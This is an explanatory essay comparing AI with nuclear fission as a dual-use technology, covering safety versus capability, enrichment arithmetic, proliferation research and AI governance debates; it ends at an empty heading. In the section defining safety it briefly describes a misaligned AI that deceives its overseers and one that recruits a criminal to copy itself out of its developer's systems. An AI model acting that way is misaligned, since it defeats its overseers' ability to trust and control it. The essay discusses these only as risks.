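# Whether AI is dual-use like nuclear fission, and whether AI safety and capability advance together

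## What do dual-use, general-purpose, safety and capability mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that perform tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as writing text, recognising images or programming. The leading systems are now general-purpose, meaning that a single system can translate a letter, debug software and summarise a stack of medical papers. The same abilities can also help a criminal or an army, so people who write about AI policy often compare AI with nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei, which can heat water in a power station or set off a bomb.

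People who compare AI to nuclear fission often claim that AI is more like fission itself than like a bomb, because it is a source of great benefit as well as great harm. They often also claim that making AI more capable makes it safer.

The claim that a technology is dual-use doesn't imply that its safety and capability advance together, or vice versa. Thiodiglycol, an example in The Conversation's *Defining dual use research*, is a common solvent that chemists can also use to make mustard gas. A manufacturer who finds a way to produce it more cheaply helps both solvent users and weapon makers, and whether the world is safer afterwards depends on export checks and on who is buying. Hardly anybody would call passenger lifts dual-use, yet engineers made them both faster and safer.

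So someone can accept the first claim and doubt the second. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) came out of a scientific meeting in May 2026 that Singapore organised to drive investment in safety research so that the research keeps pace with capability. That aim makes sense only if at least some safety progress depends on deliberate investment.

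### Two meanings of "dual-use"

In its older meaning, a dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. *Double-edged tech*, a Centre for Future Generations policy brief on advanced AI, takes this definition from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 42 countries. The strategic worry behind the definition is that a state may sell a machine or a chemical for peaceful purposes and later find it in a weapons programme.

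The newer, wider meaning is ethical and covers any technology that people can use for both benefit and harm. A contributor to *Limits of Dual Use*, in Issues in Science and Technology, dates the change to 2001, when researchers in Australia inadvertently created a mousepox virus that killed every animal it infected. The two meanings classify that virus differently. It had a clear potential for harm, since someone might try the same with smallpox. Its military value was doubtful because an army cannot easily control a highly lethal germ after releasing it, though that might not deter a group such as an apocalyptic cult. As an opposite example, the same contributor describes a drug that treats soldiers for post-traumatic stress, which has a military use that is beneficial.

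The philosopher Seumas Miller prefers a version of the wider sense. In *Concept of Dual Use* (2018), he counts research as dual-use if it can serve both beneficial purposes and harmful ones that involve weapons or large-scale harm. He reasons that some of the research that worries people most, such as experiments that create more virulent pathogens, need not have a military purpose or involve turning the result into a weapon.

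Lawmakers have mixed these meanings. The US export regulations, as summarized in MIT MIx's *Dual-Use Readiness Model*, contrast civilian applications with potential use in terrorism as well as war. The US government's 2023 executive order on AI used "dual-use" for foundation models with abilities such as helping to develop biological weapons, exploiting software flaws and deceiving people. The EU's AI Act does not apply the term to AI models, as the Centre for Future Generations points out. Readers of policy documents therefore have to check which meaning of "dual-use AI" the drafters intended. The comparison with fission needs the wider meaning because it is a claim about benefit and harm, but the military meaning matters for arms control.

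Three more terms help describe how hard a dual-use technology is to govern. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe use "distinguishability" for how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, and "integration" for how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Excludability is how far someone can deny others access to a technology by controlling an input it needs. That input is nuclear material for fission, and the best candidate for AI is computing hardware, because chips and data centres are physical objects, while anyone who has a copy of a model can copy it again. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) compared the few states that could enrich or reprocess nuclear fuel at industrial scale with the few actors that have the computing power to build leading AI models.

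### General-purpose technologies

Economists have a separate term, general-purpose technology, for a technology that spreads through a whole economy. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described three features of these technologies in the 1990s, in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*. They are pervasive, meaning that many sectors use them as an input. They have an inherent potential for technical improvement. They also have innovational complementarities, meaning that improvements in the technology make research and development more productive in the sectors that use it. For example, smaller and cheaper electric motors let the makers of other machines try designs that were impractical before. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists steam engines, electricity, semiconductors and the internet among the historical examples.

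AI plausibly has the first two marks of a general-purpose technology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research on which more than 100 experts advised, found that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week and that these systems have steadily improved in mathematics, coding and science. Use is uneven, however, and the report found that adoption probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Complementarity takes the longest to show because it depends on what people in other industries go on to invent.

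A technology can be dual-use without being general-purpose, as thiodiglycol is. But a general-purpose technology is almost always dual-use, because if most of the economy can use it, armies, fraudsters and police forces can too. The term "general-purpose AI" can be misleading, since it describes a system that can do many kinds of task, whereas whether AI is a general-purpose technology depends on its role in the economy.

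### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Its developers first collect a vast amount of text, code and images. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of these examples. A language model predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm uses its errors to adjust its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers reward the model for answers that people prefer, and give it tasks with checkable results, such as solving a mathematical problem or writing a program that runs correctly.

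A model gets its abilities from training, which strengthens whatever internal patterns reduce its errors. Engineers don't write the abilities in one at a time, and the same pattern may serve many tasks. A model that has learned to notice a missing security check in a program can notice it for anyone who asks. Some abilities surprise even the people who designed the training. Bengio and colleagues call these emergent capabilities.

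Developers have some coarse control over which abilities a model acquires. They can filter texts on biological threats out of the training data, and research suggests that this can keep a model from acquiring that dangerous knowledge. Removing an ability after training is harder. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, describes such removal as technically elusive so far and warns that it may also damage useful abilities.

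### Capability, and four things called safety

Capability is what an AI system can do when it tries, whether or not anyone wants it done. Writing a working computer virus is as much a capability as writing a working payroll program.

Safety is low expected harm from a system in use. It depends on the people around the system as well as on the system itself, and the word covers four things that need not move together:

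- Reliability is the tendency to do the intended job correctly under the conditions for which the system was designed. An unreliable model invents a legal citation or writes code that crashes.
- Alignment is the degree to which a system tries to do what its developers and users intend. ("Tries" is shorthand for what the system's behaviour steers towards; it carries no assumption about inner experience.)
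- Resistance to misuse is how hard it is for a person to bring about harm deliberately with the system's help. It rests largely on safeguards, meaning refusal training, filters, monitoring and limits on access.
- Effects on society are the consequences of many people and organisations using AI at once, for instance on employment or on people's ability to think for themselves.

Shah and colleagues divide the risks of advanced AI in nearly the same way, into mistakes, misalignment, misuse and structural risks, according to where the fault lies. An AI agent that runs a power grid makes a mistake if it overloads a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. A system is misaligned if it gives its overseers a confident answer despite having information that the answer is wrong. In misuse, the user is the adversary, and in structural risks, no single person or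 system is at fault. These areas can overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help copy it out of the developer's computers.

The word "tries" in the definition of alignment separates alignment from capability. Some people define alignment more loosely, as doing what the user wants. On that definition, a chess program that wins more games is better aligned, because its owner wanted it to win, and almost any gain in capability is also a gain in alignment. The second claim, that safety and capability advance together, would then be true by definition, whatever the facts about AI. Under the stricter definition, a system can be very good at its work and still be misaligned because it tries to do the wrong thing.

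It also allows that a well-aligned system can do harm, because developers and users do not always intend the same things and some users intend harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle. They discuss future systems with general intelligence and do not measure how often the two kinds of safety conflict today.

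A single improvement to an AI model can affect its reliability, alignment and potential for misuse differently. Suppose the developers of a coding model make it much better at finding security flaws. It probably becomes more reliable, since it can catch more of the flaws in its own code. Its alignment has not obviously changed, because the improvement is in what it can do. But it is also more useful to attackers, so the same safeguards now have to prevent more dangerous misuse.

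The effect on society depends on whether attackers or defenders find the flaws first, and there is evidence that both are using the ability. In the final phase of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, one AI system working on its own found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, and systems also found some that nobody had planted. Bengio and colleagues also cite a developer's announcement in November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion. They leave open which side will gain more. One handicap for defenders is that hospitals or power companies, unlike attackers, need tools of proven quality, and there is no standard way to prove the quality of AI tools.

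### Three versions of the second claim

*Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”*, a short post from an online discussion among AI safety researchers, argues that talking about progress on alignment versus progress on capability reduces complicated things to single quantities. The phrase "advance together" has the same problem, since people use it to make at least three different claims.

The weakest version of the claim that safety and capability advance together is that they correlate across models, meaning that models that do well on a capability test also tend to do well on a safety test. This can be true without either one causing the other, since a wealthy developer may spend more on both.

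A stronger version of the claim is that capability causes safety. One could test this by making a model more capable, leaving its safety training unchanged, and seeing whether its behaviour improves. The result could well differ between the four kinds of safety. Shah and colleagues list "improving AI capabilities" among the remedies for mistakes. Their strategy against misuse is nearly the opposite, since it aims to keep bad actors away from dangerous capabilities, though they also want defenders to use AI to repair weaknesses faster. For misalignment, they expect more capable AI to help people monitor other AI systems, but they also expect a system to become harder to supervise as its abilities increasingly exceed its supervisor's.

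The strongest version is that total risk falls as capability rises. A little arithmetic shows why this asks for more. Let N be the number of times that people use AI in a year, p the chance that a given use causes harm, and h the average size of the harm when it does. Then

expected harm per year = N × p × h.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a better model halves p, and that people use it ten times as often because it is better. N then rises tenfold, so expected harm is five times what it was, although each use is twice as safe. If people also give the better model more important work, h rises too. Total risk can also fall for reasons outside the models, such as stronger defences at banks and software companies, so a fall does not prove that capability caused it.

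Anyone defending the second claim therefore has to say which kind of safety and which version they mean. There are twelve combinations, and no single experiment could support them all. For example, a high score on a test of truthful answers is evidence about a model's reliability and possibly its alignment, but it provides very little evidence about whether a criminal can get help from the same model, and none about N.

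The alignment tax is the performance, money or time that developers give up to make a system aligned. If the work improves performance, the tax is negative, and companies have a commercial reason to do the work anyway. Differential progress is progress in safety beyond what capability gains alone would have brought. If a new training method cuts a model's harmful errors by 30%, and greater capability alone would have cut them by 20%, the differential progress is the remaining ten percentage points. To measure it, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without the method, which they cannot do simply by comparing last year's model with this year's.

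## How does nuclear fission serve both power stations and bombs?

When a nucleus of uranium-235 absorbs a neutron, it usually splits into two lighter nuclei. The split releases tens of millions of times as much energy as burning a carbon atom, along with two or three neutrons. If those neutrons split more nuclei, the process keeps itself going in a chain reaction.

The outcome depends on k, the average number of neutrons from each split that go on to cause another. A chain that starts with one split has kⁿ splits in its nth generation. The reaction dies out if k is below one and gives off heat at a steady rate if k is exactly one. Power reactor operators hold k at one with rods that absorb spare neutrons. Bomb designers want k near two for as long as the material holds together. With k at two, the eightieth generation contains about 10²⁴ splits, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram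 of uranium. Each generation in a bomb lasts about a hundred-millionth of a second, so all eighty take less than a millionth of a second.

### Why a reactor cannot explode like a bomb

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting. Reactor designers use a moderator, usually ordinary water, to slow the neutrons, because slow neutrons are far more likely to split uranium-235. A reactor can therefore run on uranium that is only 3–5% uranium-235. In a bomb, there is no time for neutrons to slow down, so it needs nearly pure fissile material (material that can sustain a chain reaction), which conventional explosives must drive together very quickly.

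In power-reactor fuel, a chain reaction of fast neutrons dies out because the uranium-238 absorbs too many of them. A chain reaction of slowed neutrons can run out of control, but each generation of neutrons lasts thousands of times longer than in a bomb. The heat therefore breaks the fuel apart and ends the reaction long before it can release as much energy as a bomb. A reactor can still melt, or burst when steam or hydrogen builds up, and spread radioactive material over a wide area, as one at Chernobyl did in 1986.

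Nuclear power stations and bombs share the industry that makes their fuel and handles it after use, but a country can't set off a power station as a bomb.

### How much of the work is already done

Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 are chemically almost identical, so a plant has to separate them by their small difference in mass, usually by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. The plant takes in natural uranium, called the feed, and produces a small amount of enriched uranium and a large amount of depleted uranium, called the tails.

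Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. Separative work is a measure of how thoroughly a plant has sorted a mixture, and the number of centrifuges and the time they need both rise with it. The formula is

separative work = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x)).

P, T and F are the kilograms of product, tails and feed, and p, t and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. The function V is zero for an even mixture and rises as the mixture becomes purer in either isotope. Since no uranium disappears, F = P × (p − t) / (f − t), and T = F − P.

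Producing one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90%, a level suitable for weapons, requires 218 kg of natural uranium as feed and leaves 217 kg of tails containing 0.3% uranium-235. V is about 1.76 for the product, 5.77 for the tails and 4.87 for the feed, which gives roughly 193 units of separative work. The table applies the same formula to intermediate enrichment levels, starting each time from the same 218 kg of natural uranium and leaving tails of 0.3%.

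| Enrichment | Typical use | Product | Separative work so far | Share of the work for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | Power reactors | 21.4 kg | 133 units | 69% |
| 20% | Some research reactors | 4.6 kg | 174 units | 90% |
| 60% | Hardly any civilian use | 1.5 kg | 188 units | 98% |
| 90% | Weapons | 1.0 kg | 193 units | 100% |

Enriching uranium to 4.5% uranium-235 for a power station removes most of the uranium-238 that must be removed to reach 90% for a bomb. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 4.5% there are about 21 left, at 20% there are four, and at 90% there is about one for every nine atoms of uranium-235.

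An enrichment plant that can fuel one large power reactor could also, if its operators rearranged it for the purpose, make enough material for more than twenty bombs a year from natural uranium. Such a reactor uses very roughly 20 tonnes of fuel a year, and enriching that much uranium to 4.5% takes about 125,000 units of separative work. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as the amount that might make a bomb. Producing that amount at 90% enrichment takes about 5,400 units. Starting with reactor fuel would be faster, since over two-thirds of the work would already be done.

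### Plutonium

Reactors also produce material that can be used in bombs. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, it turns within days into plutonium-239, which can sustain a chain reaction. Every reactor that runs on ordinary uranium fuel produces plutonium, whether or not its operators want it, and some of that plutonium fissions in the reactor and adds to the heat.

Reactors that use graphite or heavy water as a moderator are best suited to producing plutonium for weapons. But even light-water reactors, by far the most common type of power reactor, can produce weapons-usable plutonium, as the political scientist Nicholas Miller notes in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). To extract it, a country needs a reprocessing plant, where workers behind heavy shielding dissolve the used fuel and chemically separate the plutonium. Civilian programs can also use these plants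 to reduce waste and recover plutonium for new fuel.

Someone who wants to keep civilian nuclear power from turning into weapons therefore has to watch enrichment plants and reprocessing plants most closely.

### From international ownership to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

American officials understood the overlap from the start. In March 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, published a report on international control that a board of consultants under David Lilienthal had drafted. In a passage Miller quotes, the Acheson-Lilienthal report describes the industry and technology behind atomic weapons as "the same industry and same technology" that people need to raise their standard of living. The drafters didn't think inspectors could police such an industry if rival governments kept control of it.

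*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes a proposal for international ownership of nuclear technology. Nations would have surrendered the technology to an international organisation that controlled the raw materials and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States presented a version of this to the United Nations as the Baruch Plan, which failed. One study in the review concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and another also blames excessive secrecy, worries about sovereignty and domestic politics.

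In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear technology under supervision instead of withholding it. The United States would help other countries use the technology for peaceful purposes, and in exchange they would accept safeguards, meaning inspections and records that show whether anyone has diverted material to weapons. The IAEA followed in 1957.

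The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, extended the exchange to all its members. Those without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept safeguards, while those with nuclear weapons promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Article 4 guarantees the right to peaceful nuclear technology, which can include enrichment and reprocessing plants. A government can therefore acquire most of what it needs for a bomb while keeping to the treaty. Miller cites a description of the article as a "giant loophole" and names Iran as the most recent country to use it.

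In May 1974, India tested a nuclear device containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. India had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its government called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. The main nuclear exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on rules for exports. In 1978, the United States made its nuclear exports conditional on safeguards at all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, including those that other countries had supplied. The group adopted the same condition in 1992.

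### Do civilian programmes lead to weapons?

India's test proves that peaceful assistance can contribute to a bomb. Political scientists have tried to determine how often it does by comparing many countries over several decades, but they disagree.

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) makes the main case for a link between civilian nuclear assistance and weapons. Fuhrmann analysed more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete a bomb, especially if they also faced threats to their security. The finding covers help that seems innocuous, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. Fuhrmann supports the statistics with short histories of the Indian and Pakistani programmes and concludes that "proliferation-proof"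 assistance does not exist.

He argues that the training and equipment from civilian nuclear help make a weapons programme cheaper, so a government that wouldn't have started one from nothing may be tempted when a neighbour becomes threatening. But the association between civilian help and weapons programmes might also exist partly because a government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to sign up for civilian help.

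Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied a different source of help in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), the IAEA's own technical cooperation. Much of it, such as support for uses of radiation in medicine and farming, has nothing to do with reactors. But according to Miller, they found that states receiving aid for the fuel cycle, the steps from uranium ore to used fuel, were more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. If that is right, the agency that inspects civilian plants may also have made some weapons programmes easier.

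Miller asked a narrower question, which was whether countries that build nuclear power stations are more likely to seek the bomb. He recorded, for each country and each year from 1954 to 2000, whether it had a power reactor and whether it began to pursue nuclear weapons. The simple comparison depends on how he defines an energy programme:

- If the country must have a power reactor in operation, the chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year was 0.17% with an energy programme and 0.25% without one.
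- If a reactor under construction also counts, the chance was 0.51% with an energy programme and 0.20% without one.

Neither difference is statistically significant at the 5% level, although the larger one comes fairly close (p = 0.10). These rates are based on very few events. The numbers of observations imply about 15 decisions to pursue a bomb in the whole dataset, only four of them in countries with a reactor running or under construction.

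Countries that build reactors also tend to be richer and more industrialised, which could make a bomb easier to build even without reactors. Miller therefore ran nine regression models, some of which controlled for wealth, industry, alliances and security threats. In seven of them, countries with energy programmes had slightly lower odds of seeking weapons, but he could not distinguish the effect from zero in any model. The estimate he singles out as least favourable to his view, which controls for wealth and industry, is an odds ratio of 1.4. This means that a country with an energy programme had 40% higher odds of starting a weapons programme in a given year. The corresponding ratio for industrial capacity was 7.24.

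He concedes that the tests have limited statistical power because both energy programmes and decisions to seek the bomb are rare. The data are evidence against power stations being a main route to the bomb, but they can't rule out a moderate effect. The histories of individual countries support the same conclusion. Twenty-eight countries started or inherited energy programmes between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued nuclear weapons. Of the 17 countries that pursued them after 1954, only five had begun an energy programme first, and only Argentina already had a power reactor running. Scholars dispute whether Argentina wanted a bomb.

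Among countries that tried to build a bomb, having a nuclear energy programme made little difference to the chances of success. Four of the nine countries with an energy programme succeeded, as did three of the eight without one. These figures count North Korea as having no energy programme, which seems reasonable because satellite pictures from the early 2000s showed no power lines at its reactors. If North Korea is counted as having one, the success rates become 50% with a programme and about 29% without. Even that gap is too small to be statistically significant among 17 countries.

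### Why the studies disagree

The studies count different things. Fuhrmann counts agreements to train physicists or supply a research reactor, while Miller leaves research reactors out because he is studying power stations. This choice matters for India, whose 1974 test used plutonium from a research reactor. Fuhrmann also found a link when he looked only at agreements on nuclear energy, but more than twenty countries in his data signed such agreements and had not begun building a power reactor by 2003, so signing an agreement did not always mean running a power station.

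Miller also chose not to hold cooperation agreements constant in his main models. If energy programmes lead to agreements, and agreements lead to bombs, holding the agreements constant would hide part of the effect he was looking for. His result is therefore about the whole effect of an energy programme and doesn't refute the claim that technical help makes weapons easier to build. He accepts that claim but argues that large energy programmes also bring political obstacles, which offset the technical advantage.

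One of these obstacles is the attention that power reactors attract. Foreign firms deliver the equipment, intelligence agencies know where the reactors are, and inspectors usually have access. In a set of 60 declassified American intelligence assessments, analysts underestimated the weapons programme in about 15% of the cases where the country had a power reactor running or under construction, and in about 52% of the other cases. They also overestimated programmes far more often in countries with reactors (48% against 15%), so they were not simply better informed about those countries. The assessments that governments released may also be unrepresentative. Still, a state that wants to hide a bomb programme gains little if its rivals overestimate it.

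The other obstacle is dependence on foreign fuel. In 1977 Taiwanese officials met to discuss American pressure over their nuclear programme. Most thought Taiwan had to give way, because it expected to get half its electricity from nuclear power and the United States controlled the fuel. Sweden had planned to get plutonium for weapons as a by-product of its energy programme, but found that the cheapest reactors needed American enriched uranium, which came with inspections. Miller treats cases like these as evidence that it is plausible for such dependence to restrain weapons programmes, but notes that all the countries were friendly to the United States and so more likely to yield.

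Together, the studies suggest that nuclear knowledge and equipment make a bomb easier to build, and that some forms of help, especially with enrichment and reprocessing, carry more risk than a light-water power station with imported fuel. Whether a civilian programme raises the overall chance of a bomb depends on who monitors it and what its owners stand to lose. These restraints were partly deliberate policy. Miller suggests that people who believed the old prediction that nuclear energy would spread nuclear weapons may have helped to prove it wrong by putting the restraints in place.

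The restraints have failed when other governments did not apply them firmly. France used some of its reactors to make both electricity and plutonium for weapons before the United States had a strong policy against the spread of the bomb. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s but waived them when other interests came first. American leverage over fuel and reactors has also shrunk. By 2017, American firms had won only four of the export contracts for the 60 reactors then under construction worldwide.

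### What made fission governable

Control over nuclear technology begins with the material. A fission bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Uranium ore is fairly common, but neither of these materials occurs in nature in useful amounts, and governments can weigh and account for them. Reactor fuel also comes from relatively few countries. In 2017, 12 countries made fuel rods for light-water reactors, while 31 had operating nuclear power stations.

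The plants are also hard to hide, at least when they belong to an energy programme. A power reactor takes years to build and needs cooling water and power lines. In the 1970s, Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan all sought foreign enrichment or reprocessing technology and said it was for energy. Such plants made little economic sense for small energy programmes, and in every case the United States at least partly succeeded in blocking the sales or tightening the safeguards.

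To make a bomb, a country that already makes reactor fuel has to take a further step that inspectors can look for. It has to enrich uranium well beyond what its power stations need, or separate plutonium from used fuel. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactors or weapons, so inspectors learn little from seeing the plant. But they can measure how enriched its output is and check whether any is missing. The higher the permitted enrichment, the less warning they get. A country that holds uranium enriched to 60%, as Iran has since 2021, has about 2% of the separative work left to reach weapons grade, although it would still have to turn the material into a working weapon.

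Centrifuges have weakened some of these advantages. According to research by Scott Kemp that Miller cites, a country with fairly modest skills can build a small enrichment plant that needs no reactor and emits almost nothing that outsiders can detect. Most countries that developed centrifuges on their own did so undetected. In 1983 the CIA reported that it could find no nuclear weapons programme in Iraq and judged that a weapons capability by the 1990s would depend critically on a foreign reactor. Iraq then acquired enrichment technology largely in secret, and was probably only a few years from a crude bomb when the 1991 Gulf War led to the dismantling of its programme.

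The peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, yet most governments have continued to accept close inspection of it. This is partly because the technology has low integration, as defined earlier, meaning that it does a few important jobs and is absent from most of the economy. An inspector who measures uranium at an enrichment plant therefore learns very little about the country's other industries or the rest of its armed forces.

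## Does a general-purpose technology differ in kind from a weapon?

A country can use fission to generate electricity, drive submarines and produce isotopes for medicine without having nuclear weapons. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, only nine countries have the bomb today, while two dozen keep some ability to build one as a hedge.

A government that forgoes nuclear weapons loses a military advantage, but its hospitals, farms and factories carry on as before. Forgoing AI would mean losing whatever it could add to medicine, science and economic growth, as well as part of the country's defence, since AI can find flaws in the country's own software and sort through intelligence. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that the United States and China are investing so much in AI because it could significantly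 amplify a state's power. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls AI's appeal a trap. In an essay quoted by The Irish Times (2026), he writes that AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilisation will find it very difficult to restrain it at all.

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, make the fullest case that AI and nuclear weapons differ in kind. They argue that AI is "not a weapon at all" and that most of its uses will be commercial, or military uses that don't involve weapons, such as helping officers make decisions. They also argue that even an old, crude nuclear bomb changes how other states treat its owner, so the step from none to one matters most, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance, as the value of combustion engines did. They add that it is hard to keep others from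 acquiring AI, because it needs no ingredient as scarce as enriched uranium. They would therefore govern AI through bodies that set standards for widely used technologies, like those for medicines and civil aviation.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and describe it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They expect its largest effects to take decades because organisations adapt slowly.

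Part of the contrast comes from comparing a whole technology with a single device. A bomb is one application of fission, just as an autonomous drone is one application of AI. Horowitz and Kahn accept that splitting the atom is not inherently a weapon, but they argue that the bomb is its most important application in world politics and that nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. That is a good reason to think AI is much broader than fission. But the two technologies then differ in degree, even if AI and a bomb differ in kind.

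### What people use the nuclear comparison for

Amodei has made several nuclear comparisons, for different purposes. The Irish Times reports that he likened selling advanced AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that the best comparison for regulators for now is with cars, aeroplanes or drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He proposes that independent testers check the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block a model that failed. He thinks the most powerful systems may later look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", which would justify stricter rules. He also compares AI's effect on relations between states to that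 of nuclear weapons, and says AI's effect could be even greater.

These positions are compatible. A regulator deciding whether to release a model must consider what harm it might do, while a general must consider what a rival could do with a better model. The phrase "nuclear materials" is also closer in meaning to fission than to a bomb.

Leaders of other AI companies mostly make the comparison when discussing institutions. According to Horowitz and Kahn, Sam Altman and colleagues at OpenAI have argued that AI needs an international agency on the scale of the IAEA. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind cited the IAEA as a guiding example when an interviewer asked whether he worried about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs.

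Ivo Daalder uses the comparison to argue about who should own AI. In *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, he points out that governments do not let private companies build, own or sell nuclear weapons. He finds it strange that they place no similar restrictions on AI companies whose own leaders describe their technology as comparably dangerous.

That argument began to matter in practice in early 2026, when the US Department of War declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop its conditions on the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued that if a private company developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have every incentive to destroy the company. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, replied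 that a nuclear bomb "does one thing", while AI is closer to industrialisation. He wrote that Thompson's logic would have entitled governments to requisition any factory during the Industrial Revolution. He would rather ban specific destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, and pass laws to stop governments from abusing it.

His comparison explains why it matters who owns a technology with so many uses. A government that controlled all AI would control much of the economy, including the tools that citizens use to get information and advice. But industrial societies have banned destructive uses of their inventions and also restricted enriched uranium and the plants that make it, long before anyone has built a bomb, because punishment afterwards would come too late. An analogy with industrialisation is therefore compatible with strict control of some AI systems.

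Dwarkesh Patel's argument also depends on several developers competing. He writes that if only one organisation could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, and might use them to take over the world, it would be unacceptable for that organisation to be a private company. So he disagrees with Thompson partly because he expects several companies to be able to build the most powerful systems.

Rebecca Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an article for War on the Rocks, compares how the US military handles nuclear weapons with how companies handle AI. The military works to keep its nuclear weapons "safe, secure, and under positive control", which it calls surety. AI companies, by contrast, depend on distributing their products quickly and widely. Some have delayed models or initially limited who could use them, but Gibbons considers these steps modest.

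She also compares an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, with the head of an AI company, who can release a model that might eventually help people cause harm to millions. The president is elected, can be removed, and depends on officers who may refuse an unlawful order, while company executives answer to investors. This contrast is strong evidence that people do not treat AI as a weapon, but it doesn't show whether they should. Gibbons writes that if advanced models do pose an existential threat, they should have the same surety as nuclear weapons, though she doubts whether that is possible now that models have spread so far.

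People also dispute whether nuclear governance is a success worth copying. An essay in Foreign Affairs, published in Russian by Minval Politika as *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ* ("The problem of the analogy between nuclear weapons and AI"), argues that the nuclear order gets too much credit. It attributes much of the restraint to American pressure, as in South Korea, to cost, as in Switzerland, or to a turn to democracy, as in Brazil, more than to international institutions. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan were determined to get the bomb and did. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. On this reading, eighty-one years without a nuclear war owe a good deal to luck, and we might not be as lucky with a similar system for AI.

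The same essay notes that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima, which turned fear into political action. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* also objects to equating the dangers of AI with the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack. It warns that this comparison encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. It proposes nuclear winter, the long cooling that might follow a nuclear war, as a closer comparison.

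Hatz examined what researchers do with the analogy in the 43 works that she reviewed. They apply it to four problems: the early years of a powerful technology, rivalry between states, international institutions, and safety rules within a country. Few of them want to copy a nuclear institution outright. She finds that the analogy serves three purposes that don't require AI and nuclear technology to be closely alike:

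- It supplies concepts. For example, one proposal adapts the logic of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states deter each other from a dash for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage one another's AI projects. (Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all intellectual work.)
- It supplies warnings. The philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. He concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they succeed, because rivals would be close behind and leave them little time.
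- It makes radical proposals easier to discuss. Governments seriously considered international ownership of nuclear technology in the 1940s, so a similar proposal for AI has a precedent.

Hatz's conclusion answers critics who reject the analogy simply because the technologies differ, because a researcher can learn from the IAEA's difficulties without believing that AI is a bomb. But Hatz included only works that drew on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, and researchers who write such works are likely to find the history useful. Her review is therefore better evidence of how researchers use the analogy than of how often it leads them to good policy.

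### Weapons have other uses

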